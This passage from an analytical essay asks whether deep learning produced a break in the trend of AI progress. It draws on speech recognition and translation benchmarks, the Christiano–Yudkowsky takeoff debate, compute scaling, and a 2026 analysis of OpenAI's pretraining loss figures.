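| 5.1% (2017) | 59% |

Most of the sharp rise in the share of perfect sentences comes from errors falling faster after 2013. If errors fall by a steady 6% a year, that share never rises by more than about 2.3 percentage points a year, whereas at 19% it can rise by eight. This suggests that counting only perfect sentences can't make slow progress look sudden, though the model behind these figures is crude because real errors cluster in difficult sentences.

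The argument that benchmark scores understate a break has more support in translation. Human judges thought Google's switch to neural translation was worth about as much as the previous ten years of work, while Graham and colleagues' raters had seen almost no progress in English-to-German translation between 2007 and 2012. BLEU probably missed some of the gain in fluency. The evidence from speech points the other way, since Hannun complained that Switchboard scores made recognisers look better than they were in noisy rooms or with unfamiliar accents. So benchmark scores do not always understate a break.

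### What Christiano and Yudkowsky said

Translation also came up briefly in 2021, when Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated online how abruptly AI will advance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their positions. Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubles within one, because a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first. Yudkowsky thinks AI could be more like the nuclear bomb, which had no weaker version to give a warning.

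Christiano mentioned in passing that progress in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars was "a long slog" without big jumps, but he cited no BLEU scores. He thought big jumps mostly happen in fields where few people are working. When he and Yudkowsky returned to translation, they discussed its business prospects. Christiano guessed that it was worth roughly $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Yudkowsky thought the number of users could jump, but was less sure that anyone could charge high prices.

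The table broadly supports Christiano on translation. Dozens of groups worked on the WMT contests, and the records stayed close to trend. His point about neglected areas also fits TIMIT, where the 2010 result came up to 20 years early after more than a decade of little interest. But when few people work on a test, its trend is slow, so even a modest gain counts as many years of progress.

Christiano did a similar calculation for the board game Go. By his estimate, programs had gained about 200 rating points a year, and DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, allowed for a rating method that exaggerates gaps between strong programs, and eventually settled on about ten years, up from around five or six earlier in the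 conversation. Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have chosen the measure in hindsight because it made the advance look predictable.

Yudkowsky complained more broadly that "trend lines permit anything", since people can always look back and find a line that leads to what happened. The 2013 Switchboard result, for example, came 117, 13 or 2 years early, depending on which earlier years are used to calculate the trend.

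Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem, and the few in speech recognition were too pessimistic. Even Saon and colleagues, who knew the historical trend, expected human-level accuracy to take up to ten years, but the best system matched IBM's own measurement of human accuracy in two. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky, although faster progress than expected is much less surprising than the sudden arrival of something with no precursor.

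### More data, more people, more computing

Several other things changed when deep learning was adopted, and each could have sped up progress on its own. Extra recordings explain little of the fall in speech recognition errors, because the systems that set the Switchboard records of 2013 and 2014 used much less recorded speech than IBM had in 2004.

Data mattered more in translation. In Koehn and Knowles's experiments, doubling the training text helped neural systems more than twice as much as phrase-based ones. The same growth in translated text would therefore raise scores faster after the switch to neural systems than before it.

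Greater effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the EARS years, before deep networks, DARPA's money and yearly targets coincided with a fall in errors of about 21% in one year, as fast as in the best neural years. After 2012, IBM and Microsoft competed for the Switchboard record, and the ImageNet contest attracted more teams. But researchers joined partly because the new method was working, so the extra effort was partly a result of the switch to deep learning. Effort also can't easily explain why two systems from the same lab, trained on the same speech, differed by a third in their error rates, unless the lab put much less work into the older one.

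Computing power is the strongest candidate explanation. Graphics processors had made it practical to train deep networks, and labs then used more and more of these processors. Google used 576 processor-days to train one basic translation network in 2016, while Sutskever and colleagues used 80 in 2014, and the 2016 processors were probably faster too.

Neil Thompson and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper, that accuracy of this kind is expensive. In theory, cutting a model's error by a factor of *k* takes at least *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many training examples. A deep network also has to grow along with its training data, so the computing rises by at least *k*<sup>4</sup>. Between 2013 and 2017 the Switchboard error rate fell from 12.6% to 5.5%, a factor of 2.29. The rule gives

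$$2.29^4 \approx 28$$

times as much computing in four years, or 2.3 times as much each year. Labs could plausibly have managed that by buying more and faster graphics processors. So growth in computing might account for most of the faster pace, but the rule assumes a fixed method, and the labs were also designing better networks.

### If the accuracy came from computing, is it still a break?

Processors were getting cheaper anyway, and if a record improves because labs spend more on it, deep learning arguably deserves only part of the credit. Constantin similarly cautioned that the jumps in speech and image recognition might have been no larger than the returns to extra processing power.

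The older methods couldn't use the extra computing nearly as well, which weakens this argument. In Microsoft's 2011 experiments, making a shallow network, with a single hidden layer, about 3.5 times as large reduced its errors by only about 2%. Going from one layer of 2,048 units to seven made the network 2.3 times as large and reduced errors by 29%.

A method like this should change the slope of a record, with or without a jump. Suppose the error rate depends on computing *C* as

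$$E = a\, C^{-b}$$

and labs double their computing every year. With *b* = 0.05, errors fall by 3% a year. With *b* = 0.25, the highest value that Thompson and colleagues' rule permits, they fall by 16% a year. The two methods could be equally accurate on the day of the switch, and a comparison on that day would find nothing. I.e. a matched baseline can understate the importance of a method that scales better.

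Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found something similar in recent language models. They paired public model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of training text from different years, trained a small model for each pair, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text was worth a 12-fold increase in computing, while better designs were worth only a 3.7-fold increase.

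Patel and Han argue that the main value of work on model design was making large training runs possible, since big networks tend to run out of memory or become unstable. An experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit. Google's translation engineers faced a similar problem with deep stacks of layers in 2016.

Deep learning therefore seems to count as a break in speech recognition, in the sense that the rate of improvement changed. Most of the later accuracy may have come from computing power, but processors alone wouldn't have produced it. The same argument is plausible for translation, but the record after 2016 is too short and the earlier pace too uncertain to show that the rate changed much.

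### A faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

A current dispute about language models raises the same question with better data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text, from the ones before it. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts *N* tokens of text that it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

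In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a common measure for AI companies. A lower loss is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's code. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

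At that ratio, each year of new progress equals 7.1 years at the old pace, so the models gain 6.1 years on the old trend every year. They would be ten years ahead after about 20 months, without any single model making a jump. AI Impacts' method could miss such a change because, under it, a researcher starts a new trend after two fast steps in a row.

These data allow a much better test than the speech and translation records did. Every model predicted the same text, whereas the WMT contests used new sentences each year. OpenAI also reported models that made little progress, so a plateau in the data reflects a real lack of progress. On Switchboard, nobody knows how much of the stall was due to a lack of testing. The 13 models are also enough to estimate a slope on both sides of the break, while the two winners before AlexNet were too few to estimate one before it.

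With enough data, researchers can also fit several curves to earlier results and test how well each predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of them.

Like Switchboard, OpenAI's series still has the weakness that its faster progress came after a stall. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, which would mean the steep slope is mostly catching up.

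Catching up after the stall could plausibly explain the first few months of faster progress. At the new pace, loss falls by 0.078 in half a year. Averaged over that half-year and the two stalled years before it, the fall is only 0.031 a year, not far above the old average of 0.022. If the new pace lasts for two full years, the fall averaged over those two years and the two stalled years is 0.078 a year, and catching up would no longer be a good explanation. Speech researchers could compare the faster years with the pace before the stall. OpenAI's series has only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from before its plateau, which are too few to establish a normal pace.

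The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens around the time of GPT-4o, and that the figures may not be corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have raised the loss per token and made the earlier progress look too slow. The change came well before 2026, so it wouldn't explain the steep fall since February. The sample of test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

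Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from such later training and from reasoning models. If so, loss understated the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026.

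Two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text before they answer.
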